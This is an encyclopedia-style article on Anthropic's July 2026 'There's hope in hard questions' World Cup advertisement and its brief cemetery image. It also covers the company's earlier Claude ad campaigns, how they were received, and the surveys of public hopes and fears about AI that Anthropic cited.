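# Anthropic's 2026 "hard questions" advertisement and its cemetery image

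## Anthropic and its advertising before July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, released an advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions." One brief image, the cemetery shot, shows rows of gravestones while a voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to. People argued about the film because an AI company seemed to be telling a World Cup audience that AI might kill them, and because a company's warning about its own product can also promote it.

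Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, founded the company with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, they had fallen out with OpenAI over safety, commercialisation and the leadership style of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Goldman puts the founding in 2020, though 2021 is the more usual date.

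Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write, produce computer code and operate other software. Members of the public can use it through a website and an app, but most use ChatGPT instead. In February 2026 Goldman estimated that OpenAI had more than 800 million users and described Anthropic as having fewer users but being strong among businesses. Those business customers pay well, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn, it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

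Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form for a company of its size. Such a company is for-profit, but its charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Its directors have to weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but the law does not specify how much weight to give it, and outsiders cannot sue if they think the directors got it wrong. Anthropic has also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it says oversees how well the company serves its public purpose.

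Many people in this field worry most about existential risk, the risk that something kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its future. This includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if most people lived through it, but not a war that killed millions if humanity recovered. With AI, the usual fear is that people build systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Anthropic's public warnings are broader. In a post on 26 January 2026 announcing a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, Dario Amodei named national security, economies and democracy. Pulsar's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reproduces the post.

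Anthropic builds and sells a technology that its own leaders call dangerous. The company's standing explanation is that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, and that it is better for the leading developers to be ones who worry about safety. Whether this argument holds up depends largely on how much Anthropic's own presence speeds up the race, which nobody can measure well. In its advertising, Anthropic has to persuade people to buy the kind of product it warns them about, and before July 2026 it had tried two quite different ways of doing so.

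### Keep Thinking, September 2025

Anthropic had advertised before it launched Keep Thinking, its campaign for Claude, in September 2025. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* says that a five-second Super Bowl spot the company had bought the year before did little to explain what Claude was. In May 2025, Anthropic put up billboards around San Francisco with the lines "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Goldman writes that many people read the second as a dig at OpenAI, whose board had tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023.

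Keep Thinking was a much bigger campaign. The agency Mother made it, and Anthropic spent several million dollars on it, hoping to reach ordinary consumers, a market that OpenAI dominated. The centrepiece was a 90-second film. Anthropic placed the campaign around televised sport, on streaming services such as Netflix and Hulu, in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and on outdoor sites in a dozen cities. It also recruited podcasters and influencers. The message was that the world is full of problems and that "there has never been a better time to be a problem solver." The campaign presented Claude as a partner for people who wanted to think harder, and implied that it would not do their thinking for them. Andrew Stirk, Anthropic's head of brand marketing, told Axios that the ad was "both a rallying cry and a promise".

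iSpot, a company that measures television advertising, tested the campaign on Americans aged 16 to 49. Viewers liked the look and the music of the 30-second version, "Problems", and 46% said that they were more likely to consider the brand, about the usual figure for software ads. The trouble was that many of them did not know what the brand was. Only 46% could recall it, against a norm of 62%. Fourteen per cent said that they hadn't recognised the name or logo, twice the norm, and one man in his twenties or early thirties wondered whether the ad was selling coding. The 90-second version did better among people who are slow to take up new technology, presumably because it gave them time to work out what was going on.

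Given what came later, some of the individual comments are more interesting than the averages. One young woman found the opening "a little alarming" but liked the message overall. An older woman called the ad "down and depressing" and thought the product made it worse. A man enjoyed the theme of people solving problems but lost interest when the ad presented AI as the answer. Fourteen per cent of viewers said the ad had turned them off, which is above iSpot's benchmark. A few comments can't establish how common these feelings were, but they do show that an ad that began with trouble and moved on to hope could leave some viewers focused on the trouble, even when nothing in it was as dark as a burning house or a graveyard.

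By 28 September, iSpot had counted 141.5 million impressions for "Problems" on national television in the United States. An impression is one showing of the ad to one viewer. Anthropic had bought wide reach for the ad, but more than half of the test audience could not say whose ad they had seen.

### The Super Bowl ads, February 2026

Nobody had that problem with Anthropic's next campaign. In January 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *‘I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest’* explains that OpenAI said the ads would appear at the bottom of an answer, be clearly labelled and not influence the answer. On 4 February Anthropic released four short comic films about what advertising in a chatbot might feel like. It planned to run two of them four days later during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season.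 The campaign was called "A Time and a Place", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), and the films were titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Mother was again the agency.

Each film makes the same joke, in which a human actor plays a patient, slightly too warm chatbot that interrupts its advice to sell something. In one, a man asks how he can communicate better with his mother. The chatbot, a woman in a therapist's chair, starts to advise him and then pitches a fictional dating service, Golden Encounters. In "Violation", a short, skinny man doing a pull-up asks a trainer whether he can get a six-pack quickly. The trainer offers some sensible-sounding encouragement, then tries to sell him insoles that add an inch to his height. Quartz noticed that the pull-up alluded to an OpenAI ad from the previous year.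 Goldman reports that in all four films the pitch is followed by the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) found a milder tagline on a second spot, ending "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them", and says that Anthropic had intended the change from the start.

Altman replied on X the same day. He said the ads were funny and that he had laughed, but he called them "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's main principle for advertising ruled out exactly what the films depicted: "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*). He also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and said that it sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach the billions who can't pay for a subscription. Kate Rouch,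 OpenAI's marketing chief, told Marketing Brew that the spots were effective, funny and "untrue".

Taken literally, the charge has some merit, because the films show a sales pitch inside the answer and OpenAI had said it would put its ads underneath. Anthropic's reply was in a blog post published alongside the campaign, not in the films. *Claude is a space to think* promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no advertisers can look for the cause, while one that depends on them also has a reason to look for something to sell.

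The post then turned to the kind of advertising OpenAI was actually planning. Anthropic argued that even ads that stay outside the answer give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend in the chat window, and that the history of ad-funded products suggests such incentives grow once revenue targets depend on them. This is a serious argument, but it is a forecast about where OpenAI's incentives would lead, and viewers of a 30-second comedy had no way to tell it from a description of the product.

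Anthropic's spoken replies were weaker. Daniela Amodei said on *Good Morning America* that the ad was not meant to be about OpenAI or "any other company other than us", which is hard to reconcile with the tagline, the timing and the pull-up. Stirk wrote on LinkedIn that the work had started from "what people want from this technology", not from advertising. Anthropic also left itself a way out of the pledge, writing that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. It had not revisited the decision by October 2026, when Rijo found no plan to sell ads in the company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, which must list the risks to investors.

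Two other objections from that week bear more directly on the July film. Daniel Steigman, who worked on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that he much preferred OpenAI's positive outlook on AI to Anthropic's negative one, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the remark with approval. The complaint that Anthropic runs AI down to sell its own AI was therefore circulating five months before the cemetery shot. In Wisconsin School of Business' *The Real Super Bowl Showdown* (2026), Matt Seitz, who directs the school's AI hub, wondered whether a company that had presented itself as the responsible one should be running an attack ad, particularly if it wanted corporate clients. Neeraj Arora, a marketing professor there, thought the ad was sound positioning for a challenger and noted that people tend to remember negative advertising.

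### Ratings, downloads and users

Did the ads work? The answer depends a good deal on whom one asks, and on what one takes an ad to be for.

Anthropic's six-pack film did poorly in Ad Meter, *USA Today*'s yearly poll on commercials. USA TODAY Co.'s *Budweiser Wins USA TODAY's 38th Annual Ad Meter Competition* (2026) says that about 190,000 registered panelists had to score every eligible ad from one to five. Budweiser won with 4.00. More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest* (2026) lists Anthropic's film as tied for 46th of 54 with 2.45, just behind OpenAI's earnest ad about building things, which got 2.48. Panelists sign up for the poll, so they are not a random sample of viewers, but the panel is large and the film ranked well below the middle.

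Marketing specialists viewed the ad favorably. Every year, a panel of marketing club students at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, led by two professors, grades the Super Bowl commercials (Kellogg School of Management, *The Kellogg Bowl*, 2026). The panel gave Claude an A and OpenAI a C. According to Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026), people already know what AI chatbots are, so a brand now has to show how it differs from the others, and Anthropic had shown one clear difference. The marketing commentators Scott Galloway and Mark Ritson praised the campaign for much the same reason, and Galloway thought Altman's long reply had made matters worse for OpenAI by treating a smaller rival as a threat.

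The same two panels also split over Amazon, whose ad for its assistant Alexa+ was closer to the July film than anything Anthropic had made. It showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining ways Alexa might kill him. The Kellogg reviewers gave it a C and called it a bizarre message when people are already nervous about AI. The Ad Meter panelists put it joint tenth, with 3.33, far above both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many viewers are evidently happy to watch a joke about death by AI. But Amazon's ad was a comedy with a film star, so its score is poor evidence of how they would react to a serious treatment of the subject.

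Anthropic's low rating may partly reflect the other AI ads shown that evening. Fifteen of the 66 commercials were for AI companies or were made using AI. *Did AI Kill the Super Bowl Star?* (2026), a report by the research firm System1, scores ads from 1.0 to 5.9 on how well they should build a brand over the long term. It found an average of 2.1 for the AI ads, compared with 2.7 for all Super Bowl ads. The report attributed the low average to how companies had made the ads, since Google's ad about a mother and son moving house scored 3.3. It gave no separate score for Claude.

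Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, found that nearly half of social media mentions of AI ads were negative. PeakMetrics, which does similar work, compared posts about Claude and ChatGPT and found that roughly 3.5% were negative and about 15% positive for each brand. Marketing Brew reports both companies' figures, which conflict less than they seem to because Meltwater measured posts about AI commercials as a group and PeakMetrics measured posts about the two brands. PeakMetrics counted over 69,000 mentions of Claude on X, a large share for the smaller brand, against more than 151,000 of ChatGPT. It also suggested that OpenAI's ad may have appealed more widely, since anyone who hadn't heard about OpenAI's plans would miss Anthropic's joke.

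People's behaviour after the Super Bowl was more favourable to Anthropic than their stated opinions. Analysts at the French bank BNP Paribas found that Claude's daily users rose 11% after the game and visits to its site rose 6.5%. Most readers saw these figures through CNBC and summaries such as EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*. Daily users of ChatGPT rose 2.7% and those of Google's Gemini 1.4%. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* notes that Claude still had far fewer users than either competitor, so the same number of new users would be a larger percentage increase for Claude.

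The most dramatic figures come from Appfigures, which estimates app downloads. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) put Claude's daily downloads at about 63,000 in mid-January, 116,000 in early February after Anthropic had begun teasing the ads online, more than 170,000 on the day of the game, and 225,000 at their peak on 17 February. Downloads of the main rival apps were flat or falling over the same weeks. ChatGPT's were 2% lower in Super Bowl week than in mid-January. This is compatible with the 2.7% rise in daily users that BNP Paribas reported, because downloads count new installations, daily users may have had the app for years, and the two firms compared different periods.

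Ariel gives the ad too much credit by attributing the whole rise to it, to 3.6 times the starting level. The jump around the game is good evidence that the ad had an effect, since it came at the right moment and the rival apps did not share it. However, the peak came nine days later. Ariel plausibly attributes the delay to word of mouth and press coverage, but Anthropic had also released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week before the game, and some people will have downloaded the app to try it. Claude also remained far behind ChatGPT, which had 56 million downloads in January alone, according to Appfigures.

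The ad's effect on Claude's growth in the spring of 2026 cannot be separated from the effect of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military uses of Claude, and President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". On 28 February, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) connects the surge to the dispute and to calls on social media to drop ChatGPT over OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

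The advertising industry had fewer doubts. The agency behind the six-pack film won the Super Clio, a prize for Super Bowl commercials, according to Ogilvy's review of the game. On 26 June 2026 the Cannes Lions festival, the industry's most prestigious, awarded its Film Grand Prix jointly to the six-pack film and the one about the man and his mother, chosen from 1,469 film entries. In Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026), jury president Pelle Sjoenell compared the campaign to "corporate aikido" because Anthropic had turned the market leader's announcement against it. Thirteen days after the award, Anthropic announced "There's hope in hard questions".

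## What the film shows and how it was made and aired

The film is a montage of pictures, mostly photographs, over which a series of unseen people ask questions about AI. It makes no claims about what Claude can do. Several reviewers have described parts of it. None lists every shot, but their accounts agree well enough to put most of the film in order.

### The first half

The film opens on a burning house. The soundtrack starts with a sharp piano note, followed by voices, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*. Visie's *Hope in Hard Questions*, an entry in an online catalogue of advertising work, describes the next scene as a child absorbed in a smartphone in the dark. No account links particular words to the fire or the child. A burning house has no obvious connection to AI, so viewers have to make one themselves. In *New Anthropic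 Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) thought a viewer could easily mistake the opening for a public service announcement.

The first line that reviewers connect to a specific image is "Can AI be trusted?" A voice asks this over a crowd at a busy crossing while software tracks people's faces. This is the film's most literal match of words and picture, since police forces and shops already use facial recognition and many people dislike it.

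Then another voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the film cuts to the gravestones. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, describes a homeless person sleeping in the street between the face-scanning and the cemetery, whereas Landymore describes the cemetery directly after the face-scanning. Both can be right if the sleeping person is on screen during the question and the cemetery appears as it ends. Landymore's description places the cut after the words, which supports this reading. The timing makes some difference to the effect, because a cemetery shown just after the question looks like what happens if nobody brakes.

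Nobody answers the question. In Fast Company Middle East's transcript, the next question is how to ensure that AI "really does benefit the majority of people". A speaker then wonders what happens if AI "ends up taking almost all of the jobs", and what it would mean to work.

In the Free Press Journal's list of scenes, workers in what looks like a mine come after the gravestones. No reviewer says that the miners appear during the question about work, but they may, since both come after the cemetery. If so, the image complicates the question a little, because mining is hard and dangerous, and many people would be glad to see machines do it, provided the miners had some other way to support themselves.

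ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance* quotes a speaker who asks "Wait a minute, why do we have to have this stuff?" Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*, used a version of the line in the headline. Neither article says where in the film it comes, but it probably belongs in this half because it would be out of place among the hopeful questions. It is also the most hostile line in the film, and a strange one for an AI company's advertisement, since it questions why anybody has to have AI at all. The other worried speakers ask how AI will turn out.

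### The turn to hope

About halfway through, the questions change. One speaker asks "Could AI help people stop feeling misunderstood?" Others ask whether it could help them build more connections in their community, or be "a better teacher and a better mom". Someone says "Maybe it will cure some great things", including things people are not yet close to understanding. The last line Fast Company Middle East quotes is "What if we started to be more human again?"

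Reviewers paid much less attention to the pictures in this half, so it is harder to match them to the words. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* mentions laboratory researchers and racks of hard drives, and Orosa's *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public to Ask Its Hardest AI* mentions forests. The researchers would fit the line about cures. The hard drives could fit almost any line, and may well be in the first half.

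The hopeful questions do not answer the worried ones. In the first half, people ask about control over AI, who benefits from it and what happens to work, which are matters for governments and companies. In the second half, apart from the line about cures, they mostly ask about their own lives. A viewer who wanted to know about the brakes next hears about teaching and motherhood. This isn't necessarily evasive, since Anthropic calls the film a collection of people's hopes and concerns, not a set of replies. But the mood changes because the subject does, and the film gives a viewer persuaded by the early worries no reason to give them up.

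In the film, nearly all the worry comes before the hope, as it did in the first Keep Thinking film. The makers could have mixed the two. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the film, begins with four questions that alternate between worry and hope: who decides the rules, whether AI can give children a better future, whether it makes the world more dangerous, and whether it can help to cure diseases.

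Orosa quotes one line that doesn't fit neatly into either half: "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life." This plea, rather than a question, sounds fearful, but the speaker also describes what a good outcome would have to preserve.

The film ends with a person looking out to sea, and the words "There's hope in hard questions" appear on the screen. Hall calls this a new line and thinks it sensible to finish on an upbeat note. TechRadar gives the final tagline as "keep thinking", which presumably follows the title. Both lines also appear on the campaign's website, with the title at the top and "Keep thinking" near the bottom. The Stable, an Australian trade site, describes the whole project as an extension of the Keep Thinking campaign, which was then ten months old.

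### The makers, the photographs and the voices

Mother's London office made the film. The agency also made the first Keep Thinking film and the Super Bowl ads. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits Myles McAuliffe as the director, Mother-Made as the production company and Initiative as the media agency, the kind of firm that plans and buys airtime. It lists the brand as Claude, although the film is much more about AI in general than about any product.

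STALKR, which did image research for Mother, gives the fullest account of how the pictures were gathered. Its *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) describes "a broad range of still photography" that runs from candid snapshots of everyday life to photojournalism and "outright provocative imagery". STALKR says its several rounds of research with Mother helped shape the film's message as well as its look. Its European team found much of the imagery and negotiated licences for many separate pictures. Photographs generally need more permissions for advertising than for news, which may be one reason STALKR calls the negotiations extensive.

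Visie's catalogue labels the film "live-action", a term for scenes that a crew films with actors or other real people. STALKR's account is more reliable, because STALKR supplied many of the pictures, while Visie was filling in categories for a directory. The two accounts may still be partly compatible, since STALKR found much of the imagery but not necessarily all of it. Landymore thought the crowd scene looked like surveillance footage. Visie also lists visual effects and motion graphics, which would cover the tracking marks on people's faces.

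Other reviewers' comments on the film's look are consistent with it being a collection of photographs from many sources. ContentGrip noticed that grainy pictures, like those in a family album, alternate with very crisp ones. In *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?*, Creative Moment praised the contrast between dark backgrounds and stark scenes and said it had not seen the style elsewhere.

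If STALKR's account is right, most of the film probably shows real events, such as a house fire that a photographer came across and a person asleep in the street. Mother could have staged these scenes or generated them with AI, but generated pictures would have been easy to criticize in an advertisement about whether people can trust AI. The account also suggests that the gravestones were a deliberate choice, because Mother and STALKR went through many rounds of pictures and somebody had to clear the rights to each one they kept. STALKR doesn't say who proposed the cemetery or whether anyone argued against it.

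Anthropic wrote that viewers of the film can hear "some of these hopes and concerns from people we've spoken with". TechRadar took this to mean that the voices belong to real people, while Fast Company Middle East wrote more cautiously that they sound like recordings. There is no particular reason to think that actors read out what members of the public said, though Anthropic's wording doesn't rule it out. Anthropic had recordings it could use. It says on the campaign's website, *There’s hope in hard questions*, that it travelled across the United States to hear people's questions, and visitors to the site can listen to them.

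The website also identifies the speakers. One is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist whose chronic illness took six years to diagnose. She asks whether AI will help doctors diagnose people sooner. None of the reviewers mentions names or biographies in the film, so viewers apparently cannot tell whether the person asking about the brakes is an engineer, a worried parent or someone who had never thought about the subject before being interviewed.

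### The cemetery shot

The only figures for the cemetery shot come from a viral joke on X, quoted by Landymore, whose writer imitates Anthropic's reasoning and says that "we show 300 American gravestones for half a second". The writer may not have counted the stones or timed the shot, but Landymore also saw hundreds of headstones, and half a second is plausible for one image in a montage of so many. Half a second would be about 1/180 of a 90-second film, long enough to recognise a graveyard but not to read a name on a stone or work out where the graveyard is.

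Landymore's article captions the cemetery image as American gravestones, and Visie calls the place a vast military cemetery. Some press reports said it appears to be Arlington National Cemetery, the burial ground for service members and veterans across the river from Washington. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor STALKR's account names the cemetery, so the identification remains a guess.

Arlington is a reasonable guess because it is the best-known American military cemetery. But the United States has well over a hundred national cemeteries, many with the same long rows of uniform stones, and it maintains others abroad for soldiers who died in the world wars. Someone at Mother or STALKR very likely knows which cemetery it is, since licensed photographs usually come with captions.

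The kind of cemetery matters more than its name. Most people buried in a military cemetery served in the armed forces, and many died in wars or long afterwards of old age. Rows of identical military headstones suggest death on a large scale caused by government decisions, whereas an ordinary churchyard would have suggested death in general.

### Length and broadcast

STALKR lists the film as 90 seconds long. Orosa calls it a "90-minute" spot, which must be a slip for 90 seconds. ContentGrip calls it a two-minute film and may have rounded up. ContentGrip is a marketing blog that produces its articles with AI assistance, and it misspells "brakes" as "breaks" in its version of the question about them, so 90 seconds is the better figure.

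Outlets quote one line differently, which could mean there is also a longer cut, but careless transcription is more likely. ContentGrip and Creative Moment have the speaker asking who will hit the brakes "if we really need to", while Landymore, Fast Company Middle East and the Free Press Journal leave out "really". Creative Moment also has a speaker asking how to benefit "the most people", where Fast Company Middle East has "the majority of people".

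If the television version differed in length, it was more plausibly shorter than longer. Ninety seconds is a lot of airtime to buy during a World Cup match, and Anthropic had cut its first Keep Thinking film to 30 seconds for some showings. Landymore writes as though the online and television versions were the same, and nobody else gives the length of the broadcast version. At 90 seconds, the worried half takes up roughly the first 45, so someone who watched only briefly could have seen the fire and the graves without hearing any of the hopeful questions. In a shorter version, those questions might have started sooner, or the makers might have cut the gravestones.

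Anthropic published the film with its announcement on Thursday 9 July 2026. By the next morning it was on YouTube, and Hall had reviewed it for the advertising trade. It then aired on television during the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Landymore reported the broadcast on Tuesday 14 July, when people were already arguing about the film online.

The film probably aired during other matches too, although the quarter-final is the only one named in any account. On 14 July, with the semi-finals and the final still to come, STALKR wrote that the film was "airing extensively during the World Cup". STALKR was promoting its own work, and "extensively" is vague, but a supplier would be unlikely to use the word for a single showing.

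No account lists the countries or channels that carried the film. The United States is the most likely country, since Anthropic had collected its questions there and American writers were among the first to discuss the broadcast. Coverage in Britain, India and Australia doesn't show that the film was on television there, because anyone could watch it on YouTube. Visie's *Hope in Hard Questions* (2026), a second entry in the same catalogue, dates the film to August 2026. The film had been out since 9 July, so August is more likely to be when somebody added it to the catalogue than when it aired again after the tournament.

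## What Anthropic said the film was for

Anthropic presented the film as part of its hard questions initiative, in which it invites questions about AI from the public and reports what it does about them. In the announcement of 9 July, Anthropic wrote that "People have a lot of hard questions about AI" and that "It's our job to address them." The announcement contains no sales pitch for Claude.

### The announcement

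After four sample questions, Anthropic lists people's hopes and then their worries, the reverse of the film's order. It says many people already use AI every day and expect it to make work easier, change how they learn, speed up science, bring new prosperity and help with serious medical and social problems. Others worry about losing their jobs or AI devaluing creative work. Some fear for human agency, by which Anthropic means people's ability to think for themselves, connect with one another and find meaning. Many also worry about AI's capabilities falling into the wrong hands, and wonder whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

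Nothing on the list is about people losing control of AI itself or being unable to stop its development. The fear of AI in the wrong hands is about misuse by people. Anthropic comes closest when it briefly mentions its research on how models behave and how to align them, which means getting them to pursue beneficial goals. A person who had read only the announcement would have had little reason to expect the cemetery shot.

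Anthropic then asks readers to send in their hardest questions, whether about jobs, society, families, science, medicine or where the technology might lead. It says it will "publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking to address those questions" and be clear about how it "might fall short of our stated goals".

Anyone can check whether a public record of actions exists, and Orosa praised the pledge as measurable. But Anthropic set no date for the record and did not say how it would choose among the questions or how much action would be enough. The pledge about falling short is even looser. Anthropic would measure itself against its own goals, which may differ from what people asked for, and because the pledge says "might", it could list general risks without admitting that anything had gone wrong.

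The announcement also cites the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, as a source of impartial oversight. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke as a trustee. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help Anthropic anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. That has some bearing on the film's question about jobs, although a trustee's task is to oversee the company, not to reply to the public.

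### Addressing questions and answering them

Anthropic goes further on the campaign's website, writing beside the recorded interviews that it "exists to answer the hardest questions about AI", including those about safety, governance and AI's effects on society and the economy. It also says that, as a public benefit corporation, it works in the open by listening to people's questions "and seeking to answer them".

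A company can address a question without answering it, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic could address the fear of job loss by paying for research on retraining without saying how many jobs it expects to disappear, or it could answer with a forecast and take no action. In the announcement, Anthropic commits to acting and to reporting on its actions. On the website, it commits to trying to give answers, which is hard to fail at because a company may seek answers and find none. Anthropic doesn't promise in either text to reply to any particular person who writes in.

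On the site, Kamille asks, "Will AI help with quicker medical diagnosis?" That is largely a question of fact, and Anthropic could answer it with evidence from clinics. The question of who will hit the brakes is harder because it is about what somebody is prepared to do. Only a commitment would answer it, and one company's commitment might not be enough.

Further down the page, Anthropic returns to the weaker verb, saying that it addresses hard questions "through what we build, from products and models to our research and public commitments". On that definition, releasing a new version of Claude counts as addressing people's questions about AI. The site also says Anthropic builds Claude so that people can answer their own questions, and ContentGrip's *Anthropic turns AI skepticism into brand strategy* interpreted the campaign as sending people to Claude for answers about AI. If that is right,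 this is the part of the initiative closest to ordinary advertising. Orosa read the campaign more generously, as Anthropic's promise to answer the public's questions "in the open".

### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic said it had already laid the groundwork by asking thousands of people for their views. The strongest part of that groundwork is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of the general population. Anthropic (2026) published the first results on 12 June, about four weeks before the film.

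The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. They were 16 or older and lived in one of the fifty states, the District of Columbia or Puerto Rico. YouGov set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and the published percentages are weighted to match the census. The margin of sampling error is 0.6 percentage points nationally but reaches 9.1 points in Wyoming.

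Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%. Therapy and relief from loneliness were at the bottom.

Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Those figures include everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they are a weak measure of how strongly people feel. Job loss was the leading fear in every state and in both parties. It worried fewer of the people who used AI at work every day (54%) than of those who did not use AI at all (70%). Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work alongside AI or show them its limits, but people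 who were already relaxed about AI may also have been more likely to start using it.

Respondents worried more about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", but at least a quarter had some concern about each harm on the list, including that one.

The film only partly reflects these results. It includes the leading fear, in the line about AI taking almost all of the jobs, and the leading hope, in the line about cures. But none of the lines that reviewers quoted is about misinformation, and several of the hopeful ones, about feeling misunderstood or building connections in a community, are close to the hopes that respondents ranked lowest. Anthropic or its agency presumably chose them because they sounded moving or surprising.

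The survey may also help explain why Anthropic made a film of other people's questions. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Such an audience would probably discount an AI company's assurances about AI, but it might listen to a teacher or a worried parent. When asked what would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing AI development for safety's sake. Seventy-one per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing figures so unflattering to its industry.

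The survey's main limits come from its format. In its July announcement, Anthropic said the survey asked Americans to "set out" their biggest hopes and concerns, but respondents chose from lists, which can prompt worries that people would not have raised themselves. The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, but not for the possibility that people who join an online panel are unusually comfortable with technology. The answers also date from late 2025, more than six months before the film.

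### The interviews with Claude users

The other large study has more respondents but is much weaker evidence about the public. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published on 18 March 2026, describes how the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, beginning with set questions and then adapting its follow-up questions to people's replies. The first question asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude also sorted the transcripts, recording one main hope for each person and every concern they had raised.

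The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%), help with organising life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%) followed. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve large social problems such as disease or poverty. The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk, a broad category that included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, came up in 6.7% of interviews. About 11% of people had no concerns.

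People mention fewer things in conversation than they tick on a list, so comparing these percentages with those from the Public Record doesn't show that Claude users care a third as much about jobs. The difference in format could also account for much of the gap between the 6.7% and the far higher share of Americans who had at least some concern about rogue AI when a list included it.

The interviews were better at showing how hopes and fears go together. Half of the respondents mentioned saving time, and 18% mentioned productivity gains that proved illusory because checking the AI's work used up the time saved or employers expected more. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm mostly coexist within the same person, which is a more interesting picture than the film's division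 into worry and hope.

Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. People who dislike AI, cannot afford it or have never tried it had no way to take part, and those who did take part had to be willing to discuss AI with a chatbot. About 67% of interviewees had a broadly positive view of AI, and no country fell below 60%. Anthropic first reported this as the view of 67% of "people", then corrected the word to "interviewees" the day after publication.

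Others also mistook what Claude users want for what people in general want, including The Next Web in *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The article found it plausible that this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted, since the previous largest had roughly 60,000 participants or fewer. But even a million interviews with Claude users would show only what Claude users want.

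Anthropic gives far less detail about its focus groups. In its announcement, it says it held dozens in person and also convened sessions with groups whose "work and traditions" bear on AI. It does not say who took part, how it found them or what they said. The focus groups may have shaped the film more than either survey did, since they are closer to recorded conversation, but there is no way to tell.

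### What other surveys found

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation with no stake in AI, published a survey on 17 June 2026, three weeks before the film. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. *皮尤最新民調* (TechNews, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same poll, adds that the question covered the next 20 years and that about 40% expected a negative effect. Even so, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

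The results for Claude users are very different. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because Pew asked about society over two decades, whereas Claude rated each person's attitude to AI as a whole. A person can find a chatbot useful and still expect AI to be bad for the country. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 16% and more than 60%. The other obvious explanation is that Anthropic interviewed its own customers.

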